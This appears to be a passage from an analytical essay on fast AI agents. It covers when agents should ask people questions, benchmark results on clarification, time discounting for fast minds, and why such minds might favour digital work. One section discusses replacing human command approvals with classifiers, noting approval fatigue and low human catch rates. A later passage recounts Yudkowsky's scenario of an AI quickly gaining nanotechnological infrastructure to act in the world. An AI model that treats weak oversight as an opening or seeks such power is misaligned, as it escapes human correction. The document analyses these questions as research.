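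| Asks and waits for the reply | 4 hours |
| Asks, starts on the likelier line, and restarts if the reply says otherwise | 0.8 hours |

Asking a person a question and working from a guess until they reply is speculative execution. It works well here because a wrong guess wastes only a few hours and some replaceable cells.

Whether the agent can safely carry on also depends on what it doesn't know. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it at a fixed point in the work. On one set of tasks requiring software tools, they measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

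| When the information arrived | Unclear goal | Missing data source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Clarifying the goal helped little unless it happened almost immediately, because every later step depended on the goal. An agent could partly make up for a missing data source by exploring, so information about the source stayed useful for longer. When that information came very late, the agent did worse than with none. Some of these groups were small, so the percentages are rough.

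A fast agent can easily miss the period when a person's answer is useful. If a digital task takes ten minutes and the person replies after 86 seconds, an agent that asks at the start and keeps working has done 14 per cent of the task when the reply arrives. An agent ten times faster would have finished after one minute, before the reply. A faster agent therefore has more reason to stop and wait when the goal itself is unclear.

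Collecting questions into one message saves waiting time, just as running many experiments in one round does. If each reply takes four hours, ten independent questions take 40 hours when the agent sends them one at a time and four hours when it sends them together. The agent can also include questions that depend on earlier answers by writing out every branch. Three yes-or-no questions in sequence then become seven, although the person still answers only three.

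Long messages are harder to deal with, however. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures the burden on the user in units of attention. Each message counts as one unit, plus up to one if it is hard to read and up to one if the agent didn't need to ask. Bundled questions count as harder to read, but no message can exceed three units, so one combined message always scores lower than four separate ones. That probably understates the effort of answering a long questionnaire.

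When any one of several people can answer a question, an agent can reduce the risk of a long wait by asking them all at once. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of taking more than 15 minutes, independently of the others, the chance that three people all take that long is one in a thousand. But if the agent needs replies from ten people, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one takes more than 15 minutes. A fast mind could still give every conversation its full attention. At *s* = 1,000, it could spend a subjective hour on each of about two dozen people in the 86 seconds before one of them replied.

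Finally, the agent can arrange the work so that it doesn't need a reply. It might look up the answer, get permission in advance or choose a plan that suits either answer. In the laboratory example, it could test both cell lines at once, though this would require a second set of cultures.

### When a question is worth asking

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the usual value-of-information calculation to questions. If *c* is the cost to the person of answering, the agent should ask question *q* when

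VoI(*q*) − *c* > 0

Their method uses a language model to estimate each part of the calculation:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers and how each would change those probabilities.
3. It calculates how much better its final action would be, on average, after hearing the answer.
4. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting *c*, then repeats the process. When no question is worth its cost, it acts.

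Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online from a vague request. The reward for a correct diagnosis was ten times that for a correct animal guess, while the penalty for each question was the same, and the agent asked more questions before giving a diagnosis. An agent that stops asking at a fixed level of confidence ignores this difference in stakes.

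The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table gives the average reward for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a mixture of the animal and disease tasks.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The rule did worse than the alternatives at the two highest costs, and at 0.20 the agent would have done better by never asking. The alternatives had an advantage, because Dong and colleagues chose their best settings separately for each cost. The optimizer's curse may partly explain the rule's poor results, since the agent picks whichever question has the highest estimated value.

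The rule also uses the same *c* for the tenth question as for the first and leaves out the wait. If each hour of delay reduces the value of the result by *d* and the reply takes *W* hours, an agent that stops work to wait should ask only when VoI(*q*) is greater than *c* + *dW*. A higher speed ratio doesn't change *c*, *d* or *W*. It can lower VoI(*q*) if the agent uses the extra thought to work out the answer from what it already knows, but not if only the person knows the answer.

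Zhang and colleagues obtained less encouraging results when they adapted the rule for eight models in simulated customer service. The rule lowered the average task score from 49.4 to 47.4 compared with unlimited asking, and slightly raised the burden on the user, from 29.5 to 30.7. A limit of one to three questions more than halved the burden, to 13.7, but lowered the score to 44.7. When the model also checked each question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the burden fell to 12.0 and the score to 43.9. The rule may be right in principle, but it depends on models estimating the value of a question well.

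### Ask2Decide

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that measures whether agents ask about the right things. It contains 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a simulation, knows several facts that the records omit, such as that one vehicle has to be back by 10:00. The agent can ask questions before it submits a plan, and can revise a rejected plan twice.

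Because each task is a mathematical optimisation problem, a solver can calculate what each hidden fact is worth. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of a fact is its regret, which here means the loss an agent still risks if it picks the safest plan without knowing whether the fact is true:

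regret = minₓ max{loss of plan *x* if the fact is false, loss of plan *x* if it is true}

Suppose a 100-kilometre route brings a driver back at 11:00 and a 120-kilometre route by 10:00. The agent doesn't know whether the driver has to return by 10:00. The short route has a loss of 1 if the driver does, and the long route has a loss of 0.2 if the driver doesn't. The long route has the smaller possible loss, so the regret is 0.2. If the short route also met the deadline, the regret would be 0 and the agent would have no reason to ask.

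Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with similar ones that don't affect the best plan. In one task, the return time of vehicle 1 matters, but a similar limit on vehicle 2 doesn't. An agent that asks about everything learns both kinds of fact equally often, whereas one that reasons about its plan should mostly learn the facts that matter.

Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43 per cent of the participants' replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user did this in 7 per cent of replies. If each reply had an independent 57 per cent chance of containing the fact, an agent would need 1.75 replies on average to get it. At four hours per reply, it would wait seven hours on average.

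The researchers used these sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, then tested four models on all 43 tasks.

| Model | Questions per task | Important facts learned | Look-alikes learned | First plans that couldn't be carried out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
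| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5 to 28 per cent of their plans were impossible to carry out, so their main difficulty was finding out the facts rather than solving the problem. On 17 of the largest tasks, even the slight preference for important facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37 per cent of the important facts and 39 per cent of the look-alikes.

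Each model attempted each task only once, and the margins of error are wide, so the true preference could be smaller or larger. The operator also refused to answer general questions such as "any other constraints?", which a real dispatcher might answer usefully. The models might therefore do better with a cooperative colleague than their low scores suggest.

An agent could use extra computation to choose its questions. Tang and colleagues suggest a baseline that ranks questions by regret, which an agent could calculate by solving the problem with and without each possible fact. The amount of calculation grows quickly because facts interact. In one task, a 25-minute limit on rides had a regret of 0 by itself but 0.141 once the agent knew the other facts. With 200 possible facts, an agent would need to check 19,900 pairs to find every interaction between two facts.

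### How often deployed agents ask

Coding agents seldom use their formal tools for asking questions. Zhu and colleagues counted 784 uses in 2,676 Claude Code sessions, or about three per ten sessions. Codex used its tool 53 times in 1,589 sessions, or about once every 30 sessions. Both agents can also ask questions in ordinary text, which these counts don't include.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a much larger sample of Claude Code use. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped itself, the commonest reasons were:

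- to offer a choice of approaches (35 per cent);
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent);
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent);
- to get missing credentials or access (12 per cent);
- to get approval before acting (11 per cent).

Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

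In Gulati and colleagues' test of 300 sessions with incomplete instructions, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through a session and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, which is too late to clarify a goal.

### The pressure to remove human steps

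Human steps take up a larger share of a job's time as agents speed up. Suppose a job needs an hour of an agent's work and ten approvals, each taking 86 seconds. Removing the approvals makes the job 1.24 times as fast. If the agent becomes ten times faster, removing them makes the job 3.4 times as fast. A firm that keeps the approvals then falls much further behind one that drops them, even if both use the same agent.

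Developers of agents already make this argument. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) calls human review "the bottleneck" once agents work for hours or in large numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve each command and instead used an automatic classifier to block commands that looked harmful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that business customers who adopted this mode completed about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). But these customers chose the new mode, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also raised their output.

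Removing approvals can be harmless if people weren't really checking. Anthropic found that users approved 97 per cent of requests, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The software site Hyrax reports a test in which people caught only 13.6 per cent of 1,053 dangerous commands, while a classifier caught 89 per cent. The rate for people fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

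Even so, skipping an approval risks damage that a person might have prevented. If one command in 1,000 would cause damage that takes 100 hours to repair, a person who catches 13.6 per cent of such commands saves an average of 49 seconds of repair time per approval, less than the typical 86-second wait. If the damage would take 10,000 hours to repair, the average saving is 82 minutes, which is well worth the wait. A firm under competitive pressure may still skip the approval when other people would bear most of the damage.

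These figures support asking people about fewer, larger decisions. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans but approved nearly all of its individual commands. A plan gives people more chance to use what they know, such as their own preferences and recent changes missing from the records.

People also have authority that an agent can't obtain by thinking. An agent might be 99 per cent confident that a manager would approve a payment, but that doesn't give it permission to pay. A firm can grant some permissions in advance, and a classifier can block a command that would delete a database. Neither would help an agent that is building a quarterly report and doesn't know whether its user means calendar or fiscal quarters.

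## Whether fast minds would be impatient

A laboratory that loses £100 per hour of delay loses the same amount whether its planner thinks at human speed or a thousand times faster. But the planner may also mind the wait itself. At *s* = 1,000, a four-hour wait for a biologist's reply lasts 167 subjective days. A mind that grew as impatient in each subjective day as a human does in a day might give up on anything slow.

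Economists measure impatience with a discount rate, the rate at which a benefit loses weight in a decision the later it arrives. At a constant rate ρ, a benefit that arrives after time *t* has a weight of

e^(−ρ*t*)

The formula doesn't specify whether *t* is subjective or calendar time. If it is subjective, a mind with a discount rate of ρ per subjective year has a rate of *s*ρ per calendar year. The table compares the two cases for a mind at *s* = 1,000 with a discount rate of 3 per cent.

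| Delay | Subjective time | Weight, discounting by wall-clock time | Weight, discounting by subjective time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 99.99% | 92% |
| 1 week | 19 years | 99.94% | 56% |
| 1 month | 83 years | 99.75% | 8% |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 97% | about 1 part in 10 trillion |

A fast mind that discounts by calendar time is as patient as a person with the same discount rate. One that discounts by subjective time would rather have £100,000 today than £1 million in a month, and would give a benefit one calendar year away a weight of only e^(−30). It would also deliberate for no more subjective hours than a person before an irreversible act, because each subjective hour of delay would reduce the value of the outcome as much for it as for the person.

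### Reasons to discount

Which clock applies depends on why the mind discounts future benefits. Pure time preference, which is a preference for having the same benefit sooner, could logically follow either clock. An emulation would presumably inherit the human brain's way of judging delays, while the designers of an artificial mind could choose either clock or leave the preference out.

The chance that a mind won't be there to enjoy a future benefit depends mostly on how much calendar time passes first. Fires, power cuts and wars don't become more frequent because a mind thinks faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that economic pressure could lead owners to erase obsolete digital minds very often and run newer ones on the same hardware. Suppose a mind faces a constant risk of erasure and lasts one calendar month on average. At *s* = 1,000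 it can expect 83 subjective years, about a human lifetime, but it has only about one chance in 160,000 of lasting a calendar year. Such a mind would be sensible to ignore benefits a calendar year away if it had to be there to enjoy them.

Some risks do grow with the amount of thinking. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects minds to become inflexible with experience and to lose out to younger ones within a few subjective centuries. At *s* = 1,000, three subjective centuries take about 110 days of physical time.

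The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a different reason to discount. People change, and the person who receives a distant benefit may share few of the present person's hopes, plans and ideals. *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (Bartels and Urminsky, 2011) quotes his argument that if the connection between the present and future self weakens, "it cannot be irrational to care less". This reason depends on psychological change rather than on time as such. A mind that thought and learned for a calendar year at *s* = 1,000 would have a thousand subjective years in which to change, and might end up with little in common with its earlier self. It would have much less reason to discount in this way if its values and character stayed stable.

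Money that arrives later is also worth less because money available now can earn interest, which builds up over calendar time. At 3 per cent a year, £100 due in a year is worth £97 today, however fast a mind thinks. A mind that can borrow and sell claims therefore has no financial reason to turn down slow projects, a point that goes back to the economist Irving Fisher's 1930 work. Suppose a project costs £100 and will certainly pay £200 in a year. Even an extremely impatient mind should start it, because it can immediately sell the right to the payment for £194. Its impatience then affects only when it spends the money. The argument doesn't cover minds that can't own property or benefits that can't be sold, such as the satisfaction of learning a result.

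Finally, waiting can be unpleasant or expensive in itself. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the well-being a longer life brings should be measured in subjective time, and the same should hold for boredom. Computing bills also grow with subjective time if each unit of thought costs the same. But this burden is subtracted from the benefit, whereas a discount reduces the benefit by a proportion. If each subjective day of waiting costs £1, a week at *s* = 1,000 costs £7,000. That is more than a £5,000 benefit is worth, but it hardly matters for a £10 million one. A discount of 3 per cent per subjective year would remove 44 per cent of either benefit.

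For a benefit that the mind has to be there to enjoy, suppose pure time preference follows subjective time. The discount rate per calendar year is then roughly

*s*(*p* + *d*) + *h*

Here *p* is pure time preference per subjective year, *d* is the loss of connection per subjective year, and *h* is the risk of destruction per calendar year. If *p* and *d* are 1 per cent each and *h* is 5 per cent, the discount rate per calendar year is 7 per cent for a human and 2,005 per cent for a mind at *s* = 1,000. Even if *p* and *d* totalled only 0.1 per cent, which would make a human unusually patient, the fast mind would give a benefit one calendar year away only 35 per cent of its full value.

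### How people judge a delay

Experiments on people give some idea of what an emulation would inherit. Zauberman, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, asked people to mark on a line how long various future periods seemed. Perceived length rose more slowly than calendar length. People's discount rates fell as delays got longer, but most of that fall disappeared when the researchers measured the delays by perceived length.

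Kim and Zauberman (2009), in *Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting*, repeated the test with 66 students and a line that could grow without limit, so that the end of the scale couldn't distort the answers. The students judged the length of 12 periods, from 3 to 36 months, then said how much they would want in return for waiting that long for a $75 gift certificate. Three years seemed about six times as long as three months, rather than 12 times. The average discount rate fell from 119 per cent a year for the shortest delay to 41 per cent for the longest when measured by calendar time, but only from 75 to 53 per cent when measured by perceived time.

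Rates this high are common in such studies. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed the field in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* and found that most estimated rates were well above market interest rates, but warned that many other factors may inflate the estimates.

The closest experiment to speeding up a human mind used music. In *Understanding Anticipatory Time Perception in Consumers' Time-Related Decisions*, Kim (2010) had 218 students judge delays while listening to the Beatles song "Across the Universe" at either 98 or 55 beats per minute. Earlier studies had found that a fast beat makes elapsed time seem longer, perhaps because it speeds up an internal clock. Students who heard the faster version perceived delays of 49 and 62 days as about 23 per cent longer, and their discount rates were about a third higher. The differences were only just statistically significant.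 For a third delay, of 24 days, the dissertation reports the opposite effect on perceived length, apparently because the two groups' figures were swapped.

These results suggest that people discount by how long a delay seems, which favours the subjective clock if delays seem longer to a faster mind. But people's sense of time as they live through it is only weakly related to their sense of future time. In another of Kim's experiments, 175 students' estimates of how long a sound had lasted explained only 10 per cent of the variation in how long future periods seemed to them. A new emulation might still think of a day as short, at least until it had waited through a few.

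The shape of the discount curve also matters a great deal at high speeds. Kim and Zauberman fitted their students' answers with a curve that gives a benefit *t* years away a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.72*t*). After one year, the benefit keeps 58 per cent of its weight on this curve, compared with 97 per cent at a constant discount rate of 3 per cent. After a thousand subjective years, it keeps 1 part in 721 on this curve, compared with 1 part in 10 trillion at the constant rate. The students considered delays of up to three years, so neither curve is a reliable guide to how a mind would treat a delay of a thousand.

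Bartels and Urminsky tested Parfit's idea that people care less about a future self who seems less connected to them. They had 141 students, a week or two before graduation, read either that graduating would radically change their core identity or that identity stays stable. The students then chose between a $120 gift certificate in a week and a larger one in a year, with a chance of winning what they had chosen. Those told they would change wanted an average of $67 extra to wait, compared with $51 for the others.

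Bartels and Urminsky ran a second study, with 118 young adults, to check whether the students who expected to change had just been unsure what they would want in a year. They told some participants that they could choose the shop when the certificate became usable. This made people more patient, but expecting to change still had about the same effect. In a third study, 97 students judged how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would remain stable. Ten seemed harder, which made the students asked about ten feel less connected to their future selves. On average, they chose to buy a new laptop 1.8 months earlier than those asked about two, although its price was falling by $250 every three months.

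The effects were modest, and Bartels and Urminsky acknowledge that an earlier study by Shane Frederick found no correlation between connectedness and discount rates. Still, the experiments show that people can become less patient even when the length of the wait stays the same. A fast mind's patience might likewise depend on how much it expected to change.

Faster thinking could also make a mind more patient. The economists Gabaix and Laibson argue that apparent impatience can come from poor forecasts, and that people who can't think carefully about a choice between now and later discount the later benefit more. On this account, a fast mind might seem more patient than a human because it has more time to work out what a delayed benefit would be worth.

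### Interest rates among emulations

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) pointed out that interest rates would seem smaller to fast emulations, so saving would appeal to them less if their values stayed the same. At 3 per cent a year, money takes 23 years to double, which is 23,000 subjective years at *s* = 1,000. But if faster minds could also make their wealth grow proportionally faster, market interest rates would rise with their speed, and slower individuals would be much more tempted to save.

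In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, though not mainly because ems think fast. He bases the estimate partly on how quickly factories can duplicate their own mass. Ems add to growth because factories can make new workers as fast as new machines. An economy that doubles every month grows at a continuous rate of about 830 per cent a year. For a kilo-em, which thinks a thousand times faster than a human, that is only 0.83 per cent per subjective year, so the economy would seem to grow more slowly than many human economies do to humans.

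If interest rates matched that growth, a kilo-em that discounted at 3 per cent per subjective year would want to borrow rather than save. It would agree to repay up to about £1,200 next month in return for £100 today. A human with a discount rate of 3 per cent per calendar year would want to lend, since money invested for a year would grow 4,096-fold. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain that heavier discounting raises interest rates because it leaves less money available for lending. If impatient kilo-ems owned most of the wealth, rates might have to approach 3,000 per cent a year before the kilo-ems would save.

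However, competition might soon leave most of the wealth with ems patient enough to keep investing, whatever clock the first ems used. If one group of ems reinvested all its returns and another spent them, the first would be 4,096 times as rich as the second after a year. In 1994, Hanson also argued that fast copying could make evolution a powerful influence on values again, and that evolution tends to favour values that promote growth. These arguments wouldn't apply to a mind that couldn't own property or whose values its makers controlled.

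### Discounting by the step

In reinforcement learning, the designer must choose how the program counts time. Many programs count decisions, or steps, and multiply a future reward by a discount factor γ for each step before it arrives. A reward after *n* steps then has a weight of γⁿ.

A faster processor can make a robot more short-sighted if the discount factor γ applies to each decision. Suppose a robot makes one decision per second, with γ = 0.99, and can either take a reward of 1 now or work for 100 seconds to earn a reward of 10. The later reward is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 3.7, so the robot works for it. If a faster processor lets the robot make ten decisions per second and γ stays the same, the same work takes 1,000 steps. The later reward is then worth only 0.0004, so the robot takes the reward of 1.

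The engineer can correct this by rescaling the discount factor to elapsed time:

γ_new = γ_old^(Δ_new / Δ_old)

The new discount factor is 0.99^0.1, or about 0.999, and the later reward is again worth 3.7. This amounts to setting γ = e^(−ρΔ), where Δ is the length of a step and ρ is a fixed discount rate per second. If steps vary in length, the program can use each step's actual duration as Δ.

Rewards given at every step need rescaling too. If the robot gets one point per step for staying upright, the faster processor lets it collect ten times as many points per second, while the reward for finishing the work is still 10 points. Giving the robot a tenth of a point per step restores the balance.

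How a program divides a wait into steps can affect its patience just as much. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 per step. If a week-long cell culture counts as one step, the benefit at the end keeps 99 per cent of its weight. If the program decides every second whether to keep waiting, the week contains 604,800 steps and the benefit's weight is practically zero.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to measure time preference in language models, usually by asking them to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. In *EconEvals* (2025), models choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and another sum one month to five years later, so the test measures the advice a model gives as much as any patience of its own. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used sums of roughly $25 to $85 and found no consistent discounting pattern in most of the models, including several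 that reason before they answer.

Some answers may simply imitate people. When a user asked a model in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) how it had chosen, it replied that it had followed a model of common human decisions and had no use for money itself. A language model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but this one is plausible because such experiments are well known. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) suggests that different kinds of discount curve may fit AI agents better, and that researchers need to check whether a model's preferences stay stable across contexts.

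These tests can't show which clock a model uses. A prompt contains the same words however fast the hardware runs, so faster chips alone wouldn't change the model's choices. To compare the clocks, researchers would have to run an agent at several speeds with real waits, and give it some record of how much thinking it had done during each wait.

### Pausing, slowing down and undiscounted goals

A mind that dislikes waiting could stop running until the result arrives. No subjective time passes during a pause, so boredom, loss of connection and any pure time preference based on subjective time disappear. The risk of destruction remains. In the earlier example, pausing reduces the discount rate from 2,005 to 5 per cent a year.

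A mind that discounts by subjective time need not behave impatiently, because it can pause while it waits. Pausing for a year could raise the weight it gives to a benefit at the end of that year from one part in ten trillion to nearly 1, ignoring the risk that it is destroyed in the meantime. But a paused mind can't think, respond to trouble or take opportunities that expire before it resumes. As a compromise, it might think for a subjective month, which takes 44 minutes at *s* = 1,000, and then pause for the rest of a week-long experiment.

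Slowing down has similar advantages. AI Impacts reports Hanson's estimate that, because of memory costs, the slowest emulations would run at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. At a millionth of human speed, a calendar year would feel like 32 seconds. Hanson expects slow retirement to be very cheap for emulations, but warns that instability in their civilisation would limit how long a slow retiree could expect to live.

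A mind may also have goals that don't depend on when it enjoys the results. If it wants to cure a disease that kills 1,000 people a day, a week's delay means 7,000 more deaths, however fast the mind thinks. It has good reason to hurry, but no more than a human with the same goal. It should still run a week-long experiment if the result would bring the cure two weeks closer.

A mind with no discount rate might never use its resources. If they double every month, investing for another month always looks better than spending. Engineers face a related problem when they set the discount factor γ to 1 for a task with no end, because the total reward can then be infinite. A deadline solves both problems. Allowing for the risk of losing everything also works, but for the mind that risk has to outweigh the growth.

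## Why fast agents would favour digital work

Even a perfectly patient mind has reason to prefer work that returns results quickly, because it can get more of that work done. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a mind on very fast hardware would prefer to work with digital objects because material things would seem so slow to it. For example, in the teacup passage that Milan reprints, an emulation orders a replacement, reads a couple of scientific papers and takes a nap while the cup falls, none of which requires it to move anything. If the new cup arrives a day later, the emulation will have waited 27 subjective years.

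Fast agents would favour digital domains, which are fields where actions and the checks on them happen inside computers. Mathematics and software are the clearest cases.

### How much faster the loop runs

Suppose each attempt at a problem takes an hour of human-equivalent thought, followed by a test. If a computer can run the test in ten seconds, a human needs 3,610 seconds per attempt and could make about 24 attempts in a day without sleep. A mind at *s* = 1,000 thinks for 3.6 seconds and waits for ten, so it makes about 6,350 attempts a day, or 265 times as many. If the test takes a week, the fast mind makes attempts only 1.006 times as fast as the human.

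| Length of the test | Gain at *s* = 1,000 | Gain at *s* = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 seconds | 973 | 34,750 |
| 10 seconds | 265 | 361 |
| 1 minute | 58 | 61 |
| 1 hour | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 day | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 1 week | 1.006 | 1.006 |

The gain drops to about half of *s* when the test takes as long as the thinking, which is 3.6 seconds at *s* = 1,000. A mind at *s* = 1,000,000 would find a ten-second software test slow and would have reason to look for problems whose solutions it can check faster.

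This calculation depends on the feedback delay, and whether work is digital is only a rough guide to how long that delay is. Training a large AI model is digital work, but it can take two months. A physical measurement on an electronic circuit may take a microsecond.

Running many tests at once narrows the difference between digital and physical work. If a laboratory can run 1,000 week-long tests in one round, a human who works round the clock needs 1,000 hours to design them and finishes after 49 days. The fast mind designs them in an hour and finishes in just over a week, about seven times as fast as the human. A laboratory that hired 1,000 people to design the tests would lose most of that disadvantage.

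### What a fast mind would choose

The loop calculation supports the claim that fast minds gain most from their speed in digital work. It does not support Bostrom's claim that they would choose such work, or the claim that they would be better at it.

Suppose first that the mind can do only one thing at a time and must sit idle during every wait. In the time a week-long physical test takes, it could make about 44,500 digital attempts, so it should choose the test only if the result is worth more than all of them. A human in the same position gives up only 169 digital attempts. On this assumption, a faster mind has a much stronger reason to favour digital work.

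But a mind can start a cell culture and go back to mathematics while the cells grow, so waiting no longer counts against physical work. The physical test takes up the same hour of thought as one digital attempt, and the mind should run it if the result is worth more than that attempt and the materials combined.

The mind would still spend nearly all its time on digital work. Planning ten week-long tests to fill its ten incubator places takes 36 seconds, which leaves more than 99.99 per cent of the week. It could use some of that time to plan the tests better, but it would have to spend much of the rest on work that doesn't need an incubator. Someone who counted the hours might conclude that the mind preferred mathematics, even if it cared most about the cultures.

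### Turning inward, faster tools and smaller bodies

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI, expects fast minds to turn away from the physical world much more completely. He calculates that an electronic brain could run at *s* = 1,000,000 if each second of human thought took about a thousand ticks of a gigahertz chip. To such a mind, light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, about as fast as an airliner. Waiting a fifth of a second for a distant website to reply would take more than two subjective days, so the mind would do better to copy most of the internet to a nearby computer.

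Cannell concludes that every increase in speed makes distant projects less attractive, so advanced civilisations would build smaller and faster computers instead of travelling to the stars. Hanson also expects slow transport to greatly discourage emulations from space travel.

The long wait for a probe to arrive is a weak reason not to explore space, because a mind that launches a probe can do other things during the journey. Cannell makes a better argument, that the materials used in a probe could have been used for computers. That argument holds only while building more computers locally is the better use of those materials, and a civilisation that kept growing would eventually run short of matter and energy nearby. Readers also objected that Cannell's argument has to hold for almost everyone, because a single group that wanted to expand could settle the stars while the others stayed home.

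Yudkowsky makes nearly the opposite prediction in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He argues that a fast AI would first try to obtain "rapid infrastructure", meaning tools for acting on the physical world at large scale and at the AI's own pace. His example is molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. Each basic operation would be quick, atoms are a ready supply of precise parts, and the machines could copy themselves. In his scenario the AI has such machines within a week. Physical work would then be fast too, and the AI would have much less reason to prefer digital work.

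Faster thought makes tool-building more attractive because it shortens the design stage. Suppose better equipment would cut each test from a week to a day, and a human would need half a year to design it and another half a year to build it. Each test is then six days shorter, so the human recovers the time spent after 61 tests. A mind at *s* = 1,000 finishes the design in under five hours but still needs half a year to build the equipment, so it recovers the time after 31 tests.

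This doesn't make Yudkowsky's one-week timeline plausible. Critics reply that no laboratory is equipped to do the necessary experiments, and that the preparatory chemistry alone would take years. If they are right, even a fast mind would have to wait for that chemistry before it could stop depending on slow reactions.

Hanson's proposal to give kilo-ems millimetre-tall bodies would make some physical work faster without new physics. The short limbs would move quickly enough to feel normal to a kilo-em, although gravity would seem weaker and winds stronger. But the body wouldn't travel any faster than a human one, because it would take a thousand times as many steps per second, each a thousandth as long. Walking across a five-metre room would still take about an hour of the kilo-em's time. Strength depends on the cross-section of a muscle or motor, so the body would also be about a million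 times weaker than a human's, and much better suited to assembling tiny devices than to putting up a building.

Hanson also expects employers to match each em's speed to its task. An em that managed a physical system would run about as fast as the system could respond, because extra speed would cost money and bring little benefit. Managers and programmers would run faster. Hanson told Gizmodo that some ems would clean or assemble things in robotic bodies built for the job, but most would do desk jobs, such as engineering or finance, in virtual offices.

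### When the goal is physical

An agent that wants to cure a disease can do a lot of useful digital work, such as designing molecules, analysing old data or earning money for more incubators. But it can't switch to proving theorems just because that is faster, since theorems won't cure the disease, and at some point it needs a patient to take the drug. In an announcement about GPT-5's use in science, OpenAI acknowledged that turning even the right idea into a product or treatment can take years.

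A related objection from economics is that when a project needs two kinds of input and one becomes plentiful, the scarce one becomes more valuable. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* applies this reasoning to AI research, where experiments are the scarce input.

Suppose digital and physical results are equally valuable at first, and fast minds then produce 265 times as many digital results but no more physical ones. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, the figure for manufacturing that Epoch AI cites, one physical result becomes about 2,900 times as valuable relative to one digital result. This exceeds the 265-fold gain in digital output, so a mind paid for each result would have more reason than before to do physical work, if it could get into a laboratory. If digital results could easily replace physical ones, with an elasticity of 2, the relative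 value would rise only 16-fold and digital work would pay better. In either case, much of the extra value of physical results might go to whoever owned the laboratory.

Epoch AI also checked how much of a medical scientist's job consists of thinking. It judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks taken from a US survey of occupations, and for only one of the five most important. This count overstates how much of the job is physical, because the other eight tasks include planning and directing studies, much of which an agent could do at a computer. Handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples are clearer examples of tasks that faster thought wouldn't speed up much.

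An agent may not get to choose its work. Epoch AI expects AI companies to make more money from agents that browse the internet and operate commercial software than from models that narrowly assist researchers in biology and medicine. If companies act on that forecast, they will have their agents do mostly digital work because it is more profitable.

### A proof and a drug trial

Recent AI results show how much delays can differ. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991 and which says that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. By the next day, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

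Human mathematicians proved the conjecture for two dimensions in 2019, according to the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The new proof covers every dimension and depends on a differential equation that the AI constructed for it. It also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

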